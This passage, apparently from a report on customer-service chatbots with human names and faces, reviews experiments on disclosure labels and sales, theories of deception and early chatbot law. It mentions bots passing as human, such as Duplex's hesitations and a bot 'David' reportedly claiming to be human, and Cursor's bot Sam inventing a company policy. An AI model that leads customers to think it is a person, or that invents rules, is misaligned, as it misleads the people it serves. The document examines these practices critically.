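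When the label appears may also matter. In a 2021 experiment by De Cicco, Silva and Palumbo, cited by van der Goot and colleagues, a label shown before the chat began reduced social presence and trust, unlike the one in Sara's greeting. People may read a message more carefully when they aren't yet thinking about their own problem. But the two experiments also used different bots and tasks, so timing may not explain the difference. A direct test would show the same label before the chat, in the greeting or beside every message, and ask everyone who they thought was answering.

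When a bot and human employees share a chat, the label "this is a chatbot" would be wrong for part of the conversation. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI and employees in tandem* describes research on telling customers that employees may be involved. Customers who learned this before or during the chat wrote longer, more natural sentences instead of a few keywords. Sara's interviewee did the reverse on learning that no person was there. People evidently adjust their writing to whoever they think is reading, so a company that mislabels its service may also get messages suited to the wrong reader. The result doesn't show how many customers correctly understood who was answering at each point.

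Companies label their bots inconsistently. Zalando's bot introduced itself as "the Zalando Chatbot", but not all companies used labels when van der Goot and colleagues did their study, and Cursor added them only after the complaints about Sam. In the earlier interviews about nine bots, people sometimes overlooked existing labels. An audit of deployed bots should therefore record whether there is a label, how it is worded, whether it stays visible as the conversation grows, and what the bot replies when a customer asks if it is human.

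Labelling only some bots can make the unlabelled ones more convincing. In the invented example, 300 of 1,000 chats are with people and 700 are with bots. If no bots are labelled, a customer who sees no label has a 30% chance of talking to a person. If companies label 90% of the bots, only 70 unlabelled ones remain alongside the 300 people, so a customer who knows this and sees no label should put the chance of a person at 81%. The labels protect customers in 630 chats but make the bots in the other 70 more convincing. This is a reason to label bots consistently, as some laws now require, and to be especially wary of an unlabelled bot with a human name in a market where most companies label theirs.

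## What does a business gain from a bot that looks human, and what can the customer lose?

A business that gives its bot a name or a face usually wants customers to do something, such as finish a purchase, answer a survey or share an address. Most experiments on these cues measure only ratings, so the few that recorded what people did, or agreed to do, are a better guide to what the business gains.

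### Selling clothes to Teddy

For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with an American retailer that buys women's used clothes. They replaced its web form and e-mails with a pre-LLM bot on Facebook Messenger. The bot asked what a customer wanted to sell and made a cash offer. If she accepted, it asked for her address, legal name and phone number and gave her a shipping label to print. The researchers counted the transaction as complete when she got the label.

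They varied three humanlike features at random, so a customer could meet a bot with none, some or all of them. A bot with humour told one of four inoffensive jokes just before the offer, while a bot without humour asked the customer to wait and paused for five seconds. A bot with delay replied at the speed of someone typing 70 words a minute instead of instantly. The third feature combined a human first name, casual wording, a typing indicator and read receipts. The researchers called this set of cues "social presence", although the term usually refers to a feeling.

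Only that bundle included a name. With it, the bot might open with "Hi I'm Teddy here to help you" instead of a greeting that began "Hello I am an automated service bot", so adding the name also removed the disclosure. If the named bot did better, it might be because customers liked the name or because they hadn't been told they were talking to a bot.

In the last six weeks of 2018, 323 customers started a chat. The paper gives the results as percentages, which fit the following numbers of people:

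| Humanlike features | Customers | Completed transactions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| One | 119 | 11 | 9% |
| Two | 117 | 9 | 8% |
| All three | 44 | 6 | 14% |

Schanke and colleagues conclude that humanlike features increase completed transactions, reporting a statistically significant gain of nearly 11 percentage points for the bot with all three features. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the plain bot's rate depends on a single customer. If two more people had sold it their clothes, it would have done almost as well as the bots with two features. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between no features and all three.

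The researchers also estimated the effect of each feature separately. Jokes raised the completion rate by 6.7 points. The name bundle raised it by 1.8 points and the delay lowered it by 1.2, but both effects could easily be due to chance. The jokes may have had a slight advantage because they filled a gap that other customers spent waiting.

In summer 2019, the researchers ran a simpler experiment with 546 people, comparing the plain bot with one that had only the name bundle. The bundle raised the completion rate by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046). This is probably the best evidence that a human identity can earn a company money. But the result is only just significant, and the casual wording, the typing indicator or the missing disclosure could have produced the gain without the name.

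### A humanlike bot and a low offer

Schanke and colleagues also varied the price. The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the bot added or subtracted a random amount, typically up to about 70 cents.

With the plain bot, the price made no clear difference to the completion rate. With all three humanlike features, each extra dollar per item raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. The researchers estimated that at the usual price, about 13% of customers completed the transaction with the most humanlike bot and 2% with the plain one. At $3.00 per item, 50 cents less, the estimate was about 5% for both bots. These estimates are very rough because customers completed only 27 transactions in the whole experiment.

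The researchers suggest that customers judge a humanlike bot's offer as they would a person's, by asking whether it is fair or whether someone is taking advantage of them. They draw on research with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In some experiments, people rejected low offers from a human more often than the same offers from a computer, though the researchers also cite one experiment that found the opposite.

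A simpler possibility is that slower replies give a customer more time to consider whether $3.00 is a good price for a dress, whoever she thinks is offering it. When the researchers examined the features separately, the delay had the clearest effect on price sensitivity.

Customers might lose something by giving away personal information, though hardly by paying more attention to the price. Schanke and colleagues noticed that the humanlike features made a significant difference only once the bot asked for more sensitive details, and they suggest that customers were more willing to share these with a humanlike bot. The numbers are tiny, however. Four customers of the plain bot gave the size of their shipping box, but only one went on to give her name and phone number. With the most humanlike bot, seven gave the size of the box and seven gave their phone number. The pattern fits the explanation,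 but it depends largely on the three customers of the plain bot who stopped after giving the box size.

### A favour for Alex

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) tested whether people are more likely to do what a humanlike bot asks. Participants asked a bank's bot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. The bot, which used IBM's Watson software and had no face, answered the question and then asked them to spend five to seven minutes on a questionnaire.

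The humanlike version introduced itself as Alex, asked participants how they were and responded to their answers with some empathy. It also asked for help improving itself, whereas the plain version asked for help improving the service. Half the participants first got a smaller request, to rate the chat from one to five stars. This "foot-in-the-door" technique relies on people's tendency to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one.

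| | Plain bot | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire request only | 63% agreed | 84% agreed |
| Star rating first | 77% agreed | 95% agreed |

Participants who talked to Alex were about a third more likely to agree (84% versus 63%). The paper describes them as "almost four times as likely to comply", which mistakes an odds ratio of 3.98 for a ratio of probabilities.

The gain for a real bank might be smaller, because its customers would include people who don't notice Alex's name. The analysis included only 153 of the 308 people who started. The researchers dropped 97 for failing at least one check, and one check asked whether the bot had given its name or asked how they were. They also left out 22 people who refused to give a star rating, which makes the foot-in-the-door technique look better than it is but doesn't affect the comparison between 63% and 84%. They recorded only whether people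 agreed, and the chat ended before anyone had to keep the promise.

The participants knew that Alex was a bot, so the humanlike version got more people to agree without misleading them. This looks like the kind of social response seen in the early politeness experiments. Adam and colleagues advise companies to tell customers they are talking to a bot, and say that trying to fool them may be neither necessary nor desirable.

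The experiment doesn't show how much the name contributed to Alex's success, because Alex also used a greeting, small talk, empathy and a more personal request. The favour was also small, a few minutes on a questionnaire. The same friendly manner might be less harmless if the bot were asking a customer to renew a contract, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Robots on the line

In both of these experiments the gains were modest. Telling people that a telephone sales caller was a bot had a much larger effect. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, had bots and human workers make highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 randomly assigned people. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When people weren't told that the caller was a bot, bots sold as much as proficient workers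 and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling people before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

The disclosure changed what customers knew about the caller but not what was for sale, so the caller's identity clearly mattered to their decisions. About four out of five purchases depended on the customer not having been told. Luo and colleagues report that people who knew about the bot ended calls sooner and bought less because it seemed less knowledgeable and less empathetic. That judgment may have been unfair, since the bot sold as well as a proficient worker when customers weren't told. But a customer might also have good reasons to prefer discussing a financial product with a person, who has to answer for bad advice.

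Many people may have hung up when they heard the disclosure, but the preprint *Machines versus Humans* reports that its results hold when the analysis accounts for hang-ups.

The 79.7% drop in sales came from telling customers about the bot before the conversation began, but some have applied the finding to other situations. In Fox School's *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*, Luo says that sales can drop by nearly 80% if a customer "realizes it's just a robot on the line". If customers work it out for themselves, the effect could be smaller or, if they feel tricked, larger. Schanke and colleagues cite the study as evidence that customers react badly when they find out late.

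The study is weak evidence about support chats today, mainly because the company called customers who hadn't asked for a sales call. Being told that the caller is a bot makes it easy for such customers to lose interest, whereas a customer who wants her bill corrected has a reason to stay. A fluent voice on the telephone was also a strong sign of a person in 2019, much stronger than a chat window is now.

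In the pizza experiment with Sara, only 27% of the people who saw no label thought a person was answering. If a label puts customers off only by correcting that mistake, and those who make it buy as often as everyone else, then a label could reduce sales in such a chat by at most 27%. That would happen if all of them noticed the label and left. The loss could be larger if the label also put off people who had only suspected a bot, but a drop of 80% would be surprising.

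A newer field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller effect, even by telephone. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A voice bot called 11,000 drivers, some of whom heard at the start that it was a bot. Disclosure reduced the chance of a response by about 11%.

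The researchers also added interjections and filler words, the equivalents of "oh" and "um", to make some of the bots sound more human. This raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. The humanlike speech also improved results when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot, so the benefit can't come only from drivers who thought a person was calling.

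The difference between 11% and 80% shows that the effect of labelling a bot depends heavily on the setting, and that 80% is a poor default estimate of how much business a company loses by doing so. It doesn't necessarily mean that people have come to accept bots. A driver looking for work has more reason to listen than someone who gets an unexpected sales call, and responding to a call commits him to less than buying a financial product. The manuscript number also dates the paper to 2022, so the calls probably predate the spread of LLMs.

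### What the customer can lose

A customer who completes a purchase or a questionnaire may be happy with it. She loses something if the bot's humanlike presentation leads her to trust a bad answer, rely on protection that doesn't exist or say less than she would to a machine.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment on the first of these problems. In it, 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 saw answers from a simulated LLM, given either in text alone or in text and speech. The LLM called itself either "I" or "the system". When it spoke, people rated it as more humanlike and its information as more accurate, though a voice doesn't make an answer more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky to rely on, but only in one context. If a bot invents a company policy, as Cursor's Sam did, a customer who hears it in a human voice may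 be less inclined to check it.

This test used speech and pronouns, so it doesn't show that a name or a photograph has the same effect. The result for "I" was limited, which is a reason not to assume that every small humanlike detail makes people more gullible.

A name can also suggest that someone is responsible. In *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, Jung studied the effects of showing customers the identities of the human employees who handled complaints online. When employees knew that customers could see their identities, they responded faster and more effectively, and customers were more satisfied and trusting. But revealing employees' ethnic backgrounds led to bias against some of them.

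A customer can reasonably take some comfort in seeing a human agent's name, because being named may give the agent a reason to try harder. Naming a bot "Emma" has no such effect. A customer who writes down the name in case something goes wrong may later find that there is no Emma to ask about what the bot promised, though the company should still have a record of the chat.

Customers sometimes prefer a machine, and giving a bot a human identity could take that advantage away. In Miederer's meta-analysis, people on average saw automated agents as less competent than human ones, but this difference disappeared for tasks that might embarrass customers or hurt their self-esteem. The gaps in warmth and humanlikeness also became smaller for these tasks. The paper's explanation is that a machine can't judge anyone.

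A customer who has missed three payments and wants more time might explain her situation frankly to a program, but leave out the embarrassing part if she thinks a bot called Emma is a person. This is an inference, because the meta-analysis compared automated agents with human ones, not plain bots with humanlike ones. If it's correct, a company that offers help with debts should be particularly reluctant to give its bot a human identity.

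Customers who are already annoyed may also react differently. Schanke and colleagues cite research on online service in which humour helped when customers were happy with the process but worsened their negative feelings when they weren't. The retailer's jokes came just before an offer of money. The same joke from "Teddy" might upset someone whose refund is three weeks late. The experiments with Teddy and Alex used routine tasks, so we can't infer much from them about angry customers, who are a good part of the people contacting support.

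### Warm and competent, but not human?

A business could avoid some of these problems without giving up much if, as Miederer's meta-analysis suggests, a bot can seem warm and competent without seeming human. That result comes from using data from 354 studies to test whether customers first judge how humanlike an agent is and base their impressions of its warmth and competence on that, or form all three impressions in parallel.

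The parallel explanation fitted the data much better than the one that starts with humanlikeness. On a standard measure of misfit, where anything below 0.08 is acceptable, the parallel explanation scored 0.035 and the other scored 0.196. Miederer concludes that companies may not need costly humanlike features and could work directly on making their agents warmer and more competent.

This is encouraging, but the test can't settle the question. The parallel model leaves a correlation of 0.775 between humanlikeness and warmth unexplained, possibly because seeming human makes an agent seem warm. The estimated link between those two impressions also rests on only five effect sizes. The paper presents this as initial evidence that needs further checks.

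Humanlikeness also had the strongest link with how customers judged the agent, for example whether they trusted it. The coefficient was 0.50, compared with 0.23 for competence and 0.19 for warmth. So even if a bot can seem warm without seeming human, customers may still prefer one that seems human. But these are correlations, and pleased customers may just rate an agent highly on everything.

In *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, Hu, Acikgoz and Yu (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They argue that researchers have treated humanlikeness as a single quality when there are at least three kinds. From consumers' descriptions of chatbots, they distinguished physical humanlikeness (such as a bot's appearance), emotional humanlikeness (such as empathy) and autonomous humanlikeness (the impression that the bot can think or act for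 itself).

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, autonomous cues made the bot seem more competent, and people were more satisfied with it. Emotional cues made it seem warmer, but in practical service tasks this didn't increase satisfaction. Physical cues had no significant effect on satisfaction. When a bot was very emotional, autonomous cues did less to make it seem competent and so raised satisfaction less. Hu and colleagues found this in one experiment and replicated it in another.

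This would explain why two "humanlike" bots can produce opposite results. One might have a smiling portrait and express a lot of sympathy, while the other takes the initiative in solving the problem. It also fits the furniture-shop experiment, where the informal bot had more social presence but people didn't like the interaction any better. Alex's success with the questionnaire doesn't contradict it, because customers can do a friendly bot a favour without being more satisfied with the bank.

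For a phone company, this suggests that Emma's ability to correct the bill matters more than the bot's portrait or sympathetic wording. Even if a portrait doesn't make customers more satisfied, it could still affect whether they think a person is answering.

### Which gains survive disclosure?

The gains from a friendly manner seem the most likely to remain when customers know they are dealing with a bot. People agreed to Alex's request although they knew Alex was a bot, and filler words still helped on the phone after the truck drivers had heard that the caller was a bot. The retailer's jokes probably also work on customers who know. The researchers assigned the jokes independently of the greeting, so over 40% of the customers who got a joke should also have read that they were dealing with an automated service bot. The experiment is too small to show whether the jokes worked equally well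 on those customers.

The gain from the name Teddy is uncertain, because the bot with that name also didn't disclose that it was a bot. Schanke and colleagues tried to resolve this with 52 paid participants on Mechanical Turk. Half chatted with the most humanlike bot, and the other half with the same bot under the name "Customer Service Chatbot". Participants liked the disclosed version better, although the difference was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The researchers infer that the extra transactions didn't depend on hiding that it was a bot.

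That goes too far, since the test measured how pleasant the chat was, not whether anyone sold their clothes. The test does suggest that the human name made the chat less pleasant. The researchers think people soon realised they weren't talking to a person, and that some may have felt deceived or let down by the bot's human name.

Most of the sales by telephone bots in 2019 depended on not telling customers that the caller was a bot. It is less clear whether they also depended on customers believing the caller was human, since some may not have thought about it until the disclosure raised the question. The effect on the company's sales is the same either way, but for the customer, being wrong about the caller is different from never having considered the matter.

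None of the experiments on what customers did, or agreed to do, tested the effect of a name or a face on its own. A company that wants more completed purchases therefore has better evidence for improving what its bot says and does than for giving it a human identity. It can make those improvements and still tell customers that they are talking to a bot.

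## When does a brand character become a misleading presentation?

Companies invented people to answer their customers long before chatbots existed. In 1921, the Washburn-Crosby Company, an American flour miller that later became General Mills, ran a puzzle in the *Saturday Evening Post* and offered a pincushion shaped like a flour sack to readers who completed it. According to *Who Was Betty Crocker?* (Avey, 2013), readers sent in around 30,000 completed puzzles, many with questions about baking. Samuel Gale, who ran the advertising department, was uncomfortable signing the answers because he suspected that women would rather get baking advice from a woman. So the department invented Betty Crocker, taking her surname from a retired director and choosing "Betty" because it sounded cheerful. A secretary, Florence Lindeberg, wrote the signature used on every letter.

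General Mills acknowledges in *The History of Betty Crocker* that she was never a real person. Accounts differ on who answered the letters addressed to her. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Betty Crocker* credits the all-female home service department, while Smithsonian Magazine describes a mostly male advertising department sending the replies. Both may be right, since Avey says the advertising men used to consult the home service women about customers' questions.

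In either case, a customer who wrote in about a cake that wouldn't rise was right to think that a person had read her letter and answered it, though she was wrong about that person's name and perhaps their sex. The official portrait of 1936 showed a face that was nobody's, like an AI-generated face today, but the artist Neysa McMein created it by blending the features of real women who worked in the company's home service department.

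In 1945, *Fortune* magazine named Betty Crocker the second most popular woman in America, after Eleanor Roosevelt. The ranking doesn't show how many people thought she was real, because people can be fond of a character they know is invented.

A call-centre worker who calls herself Emma instead of using her real name misrepresents even less. She may want to stop angry customers from finding her online, or she may be tired of spelling her real name. Her employer may also have a worse reason, such as hiding which country she works in. The customer is wrong about the agent's name but right that a person is reading the messages. That person might notice that the customer is upset, ask a manager to make an exception, or feel bad about giving the wrong advice.

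When a company names its bot Emma, the name is accurate as far as it goes, but no person is reading the customer's messages. Customers may well rely on there being a person, though they seldom rely on an agent's exact name.

But the older practice wasn't completely harmless. Gale chose a woman's name because he thought customers cared who was advising them. If men wrote some of the replies, by his own reasoning the signature misled customers about something that mattered to them.

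### Misleading without a false statement

Most bots with human names never falsely claim to be real people, but they can still mislead. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that telephoned a hair salon to book an appointment. *Deceitful Media* (Natale, 2021) recounts that its synthetic voice paused and hesitated to sound more credible, and that the salon's employee apparently believed she was talking to a person. One critic called the demonstration "straight up, deliberate deception", even though a hesitation isn't a false statement. Others suspected that Google had doctored the recording, so the example illustrates the problem better than it shows how well Duplex worked.

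The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which Danaher (2020) uses to discuss robots in *Robot Betrayal*, helps explain how this works. Grice thought that people normally expect a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and use this expectation to work out what the speaker means. An implicature is what the speaker conveys in this way beyond the literal meaning of the words.

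Suppose a bot writes, "Hi, I'm Emma from customer care." This is literally true, since the bot is named Emma and belongs to customer care. But the customer expects an introduction to include whatever they need to know about who is answering. They would expect to be told if Emma were a program, so when the greeting doesn't mention it, they conclude that Emma is a person.

Her reasoning depends on what she expects before she reads the greeting. If customers assumed that every chat agent was a program unless told otherwise, a bot would not need to identify itself as one, and its greeting would not suggest that a person was answering.

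A speaker can cancel an implicature, unlike a statement, without contradiction. "I'm Emma, a chatbot" makes sense, but "I'm a human being, a chatbot" doesn't. Adding "a chatbot" to a greeting can therefore correct the impression that Emma is human. For the same reason, a company that leaves those words out can insist that it never claimed she was.

Danaher also discusses Isaac and Bridewell's account that a speaker can deceive with a true statement by breaking conversational norms for an ulterior purpose. One of their examples is paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. A customer might ask, "Are you a real person?" and get the reply, "I'm Emma, and I've been on the support team since 2023!" The reply could be true of a bot the company installed in 2023, but it doesn't answer the question, and its main use is to stop the customer from asking again.

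Whether a stock photograph misleads customers depends on where the company puts it. In most messaging apps, the small picture next to a message shows who sent it, so customers assume the woman in the picture is the sender. If the same photograph ran across the top of the company's help page, hardly anyone would think she was answering the e-mails. A logo next to the message suggests that the message comes from the company, without indicating whether a person or a bot wrote it.

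### Three theories of deception

Danaher says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike appearance, in a way that violates people's usual expectations of such signals and serves an ulterior end. That end may be the robot's own or someone else's. He is writing about robots with bodies, but the definition also makes sense for chatbots. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

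"External state deception" means deception about the outside world. An example would be the company having its bot falsely tell customers that refunds were impossible, regardless of the bot's picture. The login rule that Cursor's bot Sam invented looks similar but served no apparent purpose, so on this definition it was a mistake rather than a deception.

In "superficial state deception", a robot suggests that it has an ability or inner state that it lacks. Emma's "Oh no, sorry about that!", for example, suggests sympathy. Danaher thinks this usually isn't deception. We can't see into other people's minds, so we judge their feelings by their behaviour. He argues that, for ethical purposes, we should judge robots the same way. In his view, if a robot's behaviour is consistent and rich enough, that is the best evidence of feeling anyone could have. Others strongly disagree, including the sociologist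 Sherry Turkle, who wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

Even if Danaher is right, his argument doesn't excuse Emma's photograph. The company can easily check whether Emma is an employee, even if it may be hard to say whether she is sorry. Danaher himself says that eyes painted on a robot shouldn't convince you that it can see. A photograph of a woman in a headset is a similar kind of evidence, since it doesn't depend on anything the bot can do.

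"Hidden state deception" means using a signal to conceal an ability or state that the robot has. In Danaher's example, taken from Kaminsky and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while filming them with a concealed camera. This category fits the photograph best, because a human face can hide that a program is writing the replies.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls some cases of it betrayal. But betrayal requires a close relationship, such as friendship, which he thinks people can have with a companion robot. He accepts that other robots, such as one that makes coffee, may only ever have a simple commercial relationship with the people they serve. A billing bot is much more like the coffee robot, so Emma's photograph could deceive customers without betraying them. An investment adviser like "David" might be a harder case, since Danaher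 notes that some professional relationships also involve special duties of loyalty.

Leong and Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) develops the idea of "dishonest anthropomorphism". As Danaher summarises their concern, humanlike features automatically lead people to expect humanlike behaviour, which makes it easier to hide what a machine can do. A human face on a support bot could lead a customer to assume that it will forget her by next week, as a human agent probably would. The bot's software could in fact compare what she writes today with all her earlier chats and alert the sales department when she sounds short of money.

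This problem can remain even if customers know that Emma is a bot, because the friendly face may still make them less careful about what they reveal. But if the company uses the chat only in ways it would use a chat with a human agent, the face can hide little except that Emma is a program.

Natale proposes the term "banal deception" for a much more ordinary practice, in which designers use people's tendency to see personality in voices, names and wording. Users go along with it because it makes the product easier or more pleasant to use, and they don't think of it as deception. In a later article, *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) explains that he originally meant the term for machines that don't pass as human but still use humanlike features to get a social response. A good example is a customer who types "thanks, Emma!" despite knowing that Emma is a bot.

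The same photograph of "Emma" can produce banal deception in a customer who knows she is a bot but goes along with the character, and ordinary deception in one who thinks she is a woman in an office. The second customer is mistaken about who is answering.

Natale compares these techniques with perspective in painting and moving pictures in the cinema, for which nobody blames the artist. People in a cinema know that they are watching a film, so the comparison works for the first customer but badly for the second. Natale also argues that banal deception is more or less acceptable depending on its outcome. A companion bot that makes its owner feel affection may seem innocent until the company uses that affection to influence how the owner votes.

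### Four possible tests

These theories help describe what a company is doing, but the company also needs a way to decide whether a particular name and picture are acceptable. It could ask what the designers intended, what customers are likely to believe, whether that belief affects their decisions, and how easily they can find out the truth.

Intent matters most when assigning blame. A company that chose Emma's photograph because it made more people think she was real has behaved worse than one that used the default picture in its chat software. But outsiders seldom know why a company chose a picture, and a designer who only wanted to seem friendly can still mislead people. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require intention and that we should look at the person deceived. Intent can also change. A company that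 learns a quarter of its customers take its bot for a person and changes nothing can no longer call the mistake an accident.

The second test is about what customers are likely to believe. A company can measure this by asking customers after a chat who they think was answering. It is less clear what share of mistaken customers would be acceptable. If a company has a million chats a year, 5% is 50,000 chats. Some customers will also make this mistake about the plainest bot, so the company should compare the two. If 10% take a bot with a logo for a person and 30% take Emma for one, then the name and photograph account for 20 percentage points. (Courts have their own way of deciding whose beliefs count, usually by imagining a reasonable person.)

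If a customer only asks when the shop closes, mistaking the bot for a person makes no difference to the answer she gets. The mistake matters more if it leads her to buy something, drop a complaint, trust advice without checking it or reveal something private. DeVrio and colleagues mention research suggesting that people who trust a humanlike system too much may disclose sensitive information without understanding the privacy risks. The two telephone experiments on disclosure suggest that how much the mistake matters depends on the setting.

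This test alone would be too lenient. AIhub's *The AI pretenders* (2022) argues that misleading people is almost always an ethical problem because of how it treats them, not just because of what they lose. A customer who gets a full refund and then discovers that Emma was a bot has lost nothing, but she may reasonably feel resentful if the company wanted her to think Emma was a person.

The last test is how easily customers can correct the mistake, preferably before they act on it. A label next to every message helps more than one in the greeting. AIhub doubts that fine print has any real effect when everything else about a bot is lifelike. A truthful answer to "are you a bot?" also helps, but only customers who are suspicious enough to ask.

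The first test should be whether customers are likely to believe a person is answering, because if hardly anyone is, there is little to correct and no worrying effect on decisions. The effect on decisions then shows how much the mistake matters, and how easily it can be corrected shows how long it is likely to last. The company's intent matters more to how harshly it should be judged than to whether it should change the picture.

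### Five bots

The table applies the tests to five bots, listed from least to most likely to mislead. The entries are judgements, not measurements. In each case, a customer wants a bill corrected, and a bot writes every message and tells the truth if she asks what it is.

| Presentation | Apparent intent | Likely belief | Effect on decisions | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Billio" with the company's logo | To promote a brand | Mostly that it is a product, though some may imagine an employee typing | Probably small | Easy: she can ask |
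| "Emma" with a cartoon face and "AI" beside every message | To seem friendly | That it is a bot, if she notices the label | Small | Very easy: the label stays on the screen |
| "Sam" at the end of an e-mail, with no label | Unclear | Quite possibly that an employee wrote it | She may treat the reply as an employee's considered decision | Slow: she has to write back and wait |
| "Emma, Customer Care Specialist" with a stock photograph and no label | Hard to explain except as an attempt to look like staff | That a person is answering, unless the conversation suggests otherwise | She may expect judgement and discretion, and explain more than she would to a program | Possible, if she becomes suspicious |
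| A real employee's name and photograph, with no label | To look like that employee | That this particular person is answering | She may also rely on the employee's experience and reputation | Difficult: a web search seems to confirm the mistake |

Billio and the labelled Emma pass all four tests fairly comfortably. Emma passes mainly because of the label, and more customers would miss it if the company moved it to small type at the bottom of the window. The cartoon would then be the best remaining protection, because it suggests a person less strongly than a photograph does.

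Sam is the hardest of the five to judge. In Reani and colleagues' large experiment, a first name alone did almost nothing to make an investment adviser seem human. But while a name in a chat window may only give the customer something to call the agent, a signature, like Betty Crocker's, presents the named person as the writer of the message. Sam's signature is probably misleading, but its effect on decisions may be modest, because a customer could act on an official reply in the same way whoever she thought wrote it. The company could easily avoid the problem by signing the e-mail with its own name and adding that an AI system wrote it.

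The unlabelled Emma with a stock photograph does badly on nearly every test. The job title makes it worse, since a customer could imagine a product called Emma but would hardly expect software to be a "Customer Care Specialist". The layout would be just as misleading if the designers had copied it from the one they used for human agents, though that would be a reason to blame them less.

A real employee's photograph is the most misleading of the five when a bot writes and sends everything. It may be accurate if an AI system drafts the replies and the employee reads, edits and sends them. The customer might still want to know that an AI drafted them, but she would be right to think that this employee was dealing with her bill. If a bot starts the chat and the employee takes over later, the picture should change at the handover.

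### Four defences

Some customers still mistake bots for people. About a quarter of the people who saw no label in the pizza experiment took a scripted bot for a human, and many of Cursor's customers seem to have made the same mistake about Sam. These mistakes weaken a company's strongest defence, which is that everyone expects bots now. The greeting "I'm Emma" suggests a person only to customers who don't already assume that a bot is answering, so the defence will get stronger as bots take over more chats. But a company can't be sure that its least experienced customers expect a bot.

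The defence that everyone already knows they are talking to a bot also fits badly with another common argument, that labels drive customers away. If everyone knew, a label would tell them nothing new. A company could reply that some customers half know and don't like being reminded. That may be true, but it is a weaker defence than saying that customers know, because it means the company benefits when they don't think about it.

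Another argument is that a name is only a label, since people name ships and storms without thinking they are human. The evidence on how human a bot seems supports this fairly well for a first name in a chat window, but the argument doesn't extend to a surname, a job title or a photograph. The comparison is also imperfect because ships and storms don't send messages, whereas the name on a chat message identifies its sender.

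Companies also say that customers like humanlike bots, and some customers do. Natale lists usefulness to the user as a defining feature of banal deception. But customers can usually get what they like about these bots without believing that a person is answering, as people did with Alex, the friendly bot in the bank experiment.

Isaac and Bridewell would allow a robot to deceive people for a greater good, and they count smooth social relations among such goods. This could justify a white lie when the truth would damage those relations. It is much harder to justify hiding that a support bot is a bot this way, since the bot can be just as polite with a label. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. If Emma is labelled as a bot, its friendly manner could serve both the customer and the company. If the company removes the label because it expects to sell more, Emma's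 presentation mainly serves the company.

Human agents use pseudonyms too, which is the last defence of giving a bot a human character. But a pseudonym misrepresents only the agent's name, and it may protect the agent from harassment, whereas a bot has no private life to protect. The comparison would be closer if a company also gave its human agents stock photographs and invented careers. Customers could then fairly complain about those agents too, but they would still be right to think a person was answering.

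### What an AI developer's rules can cover

Many companies pay to use another company's language model in their support bot. The model's developer can set rules about how the model presents itself. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It distinguishes "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, from the end users who talk to those products. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, but says these should never conflict with the constitution.

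The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant rule in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude should never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and it should never deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely wants to know. This applies "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona", which implies that a business may give Claude another name and character. A phone company could therefore call its bot Emma, but it couldn't properly instruct the bot to tell a worried customer that it was human. If the American Express customer's "David" was a bot, such a rule would forbid its claim to be human, though the reports don't show which company's model it might have used.

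The word "sincerely" leaves the model to judge why someone is asking. This makes sense for games and fiction, where a user may ask a character whether it is human as part of the story. In customer service, nearly everyone who asks probably wants to know. Still, a customer who writes "you're amazing, are you even human?" may be joking, giving a compliment or really wondering. Emma could thank the customer and mention that it is an AI without doing any harm.

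The part of the rule about deceiving people applies even if nobody asks whether Emma is human, so it should stop the bot from volunteering that it has just come back from lunch. It is less clear whether "Hi, I'm Emma" breaks the rule. The greeting is harmless next to a robot icon, but next to a photograph and a job title it helps to give the false impression that a person is answering. The model may not be able to tell which of these the customer sees, because the business designs the chat window and doesn't have to send the model the picture.

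When nobody asks whether the bot is human, the business still makes most of the choices that affect what customers believe. It chooses the name, face and job title, whether to include a label, and how large to make it. It could also answer the question "are you human?" with a prewritten reply before the message reaches the model. A developer could address some of this by setting conditions for its business customers, such as requiring a visible label wherever its model appears under a human name. A rule about what the model writes can't control the label, and the customers most convinced by Emma's photograph are the least likely to ask whether she is real.

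## What does the law require of a bot with a human name and face?

None of the rules below forbids a company from giving its bot a human name or face. Each rule depends on what the company intended, what customers are likely to believe, or whether the company told them they were dealing with a bot. California passed a law based on intent in 2018 and one based on customers' likely beliefs in 2026, and the same bot can comply with one and violate the other.

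### Intent: California's law of 2018

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, summarises the older law, SB 1001. A person breaks this law only if they use a bot to communicate online with someone in California and intend to mislead them about its artificial identity. Their purpose must also be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

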